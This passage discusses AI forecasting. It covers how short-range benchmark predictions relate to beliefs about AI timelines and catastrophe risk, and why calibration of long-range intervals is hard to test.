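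People who disagree about the long run tend to agree about next year. In the 2025 survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Someone may expect a late date because they think benchmarks will rise slowly, or because they think high scores will mean little for real work. Benchmark results can be evidence against the first view but not the second. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was not correlated with beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

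There are also far too few long-range outcomes to check intervals against. If a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time, a standard test would need about 35 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the problem. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and almost no ten-year forecasts have resolved.

A bad short-range record is more informative about long-range forecasts than a good one. If someone's 80% intervals for next year's revenue contain the actual figure 58% of the time, their intervals for 2036 are very unlikely to be wide enough, because every source of error has longer to grow. Forecasts made eight years ahead can be tested in 2030, when the next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves.
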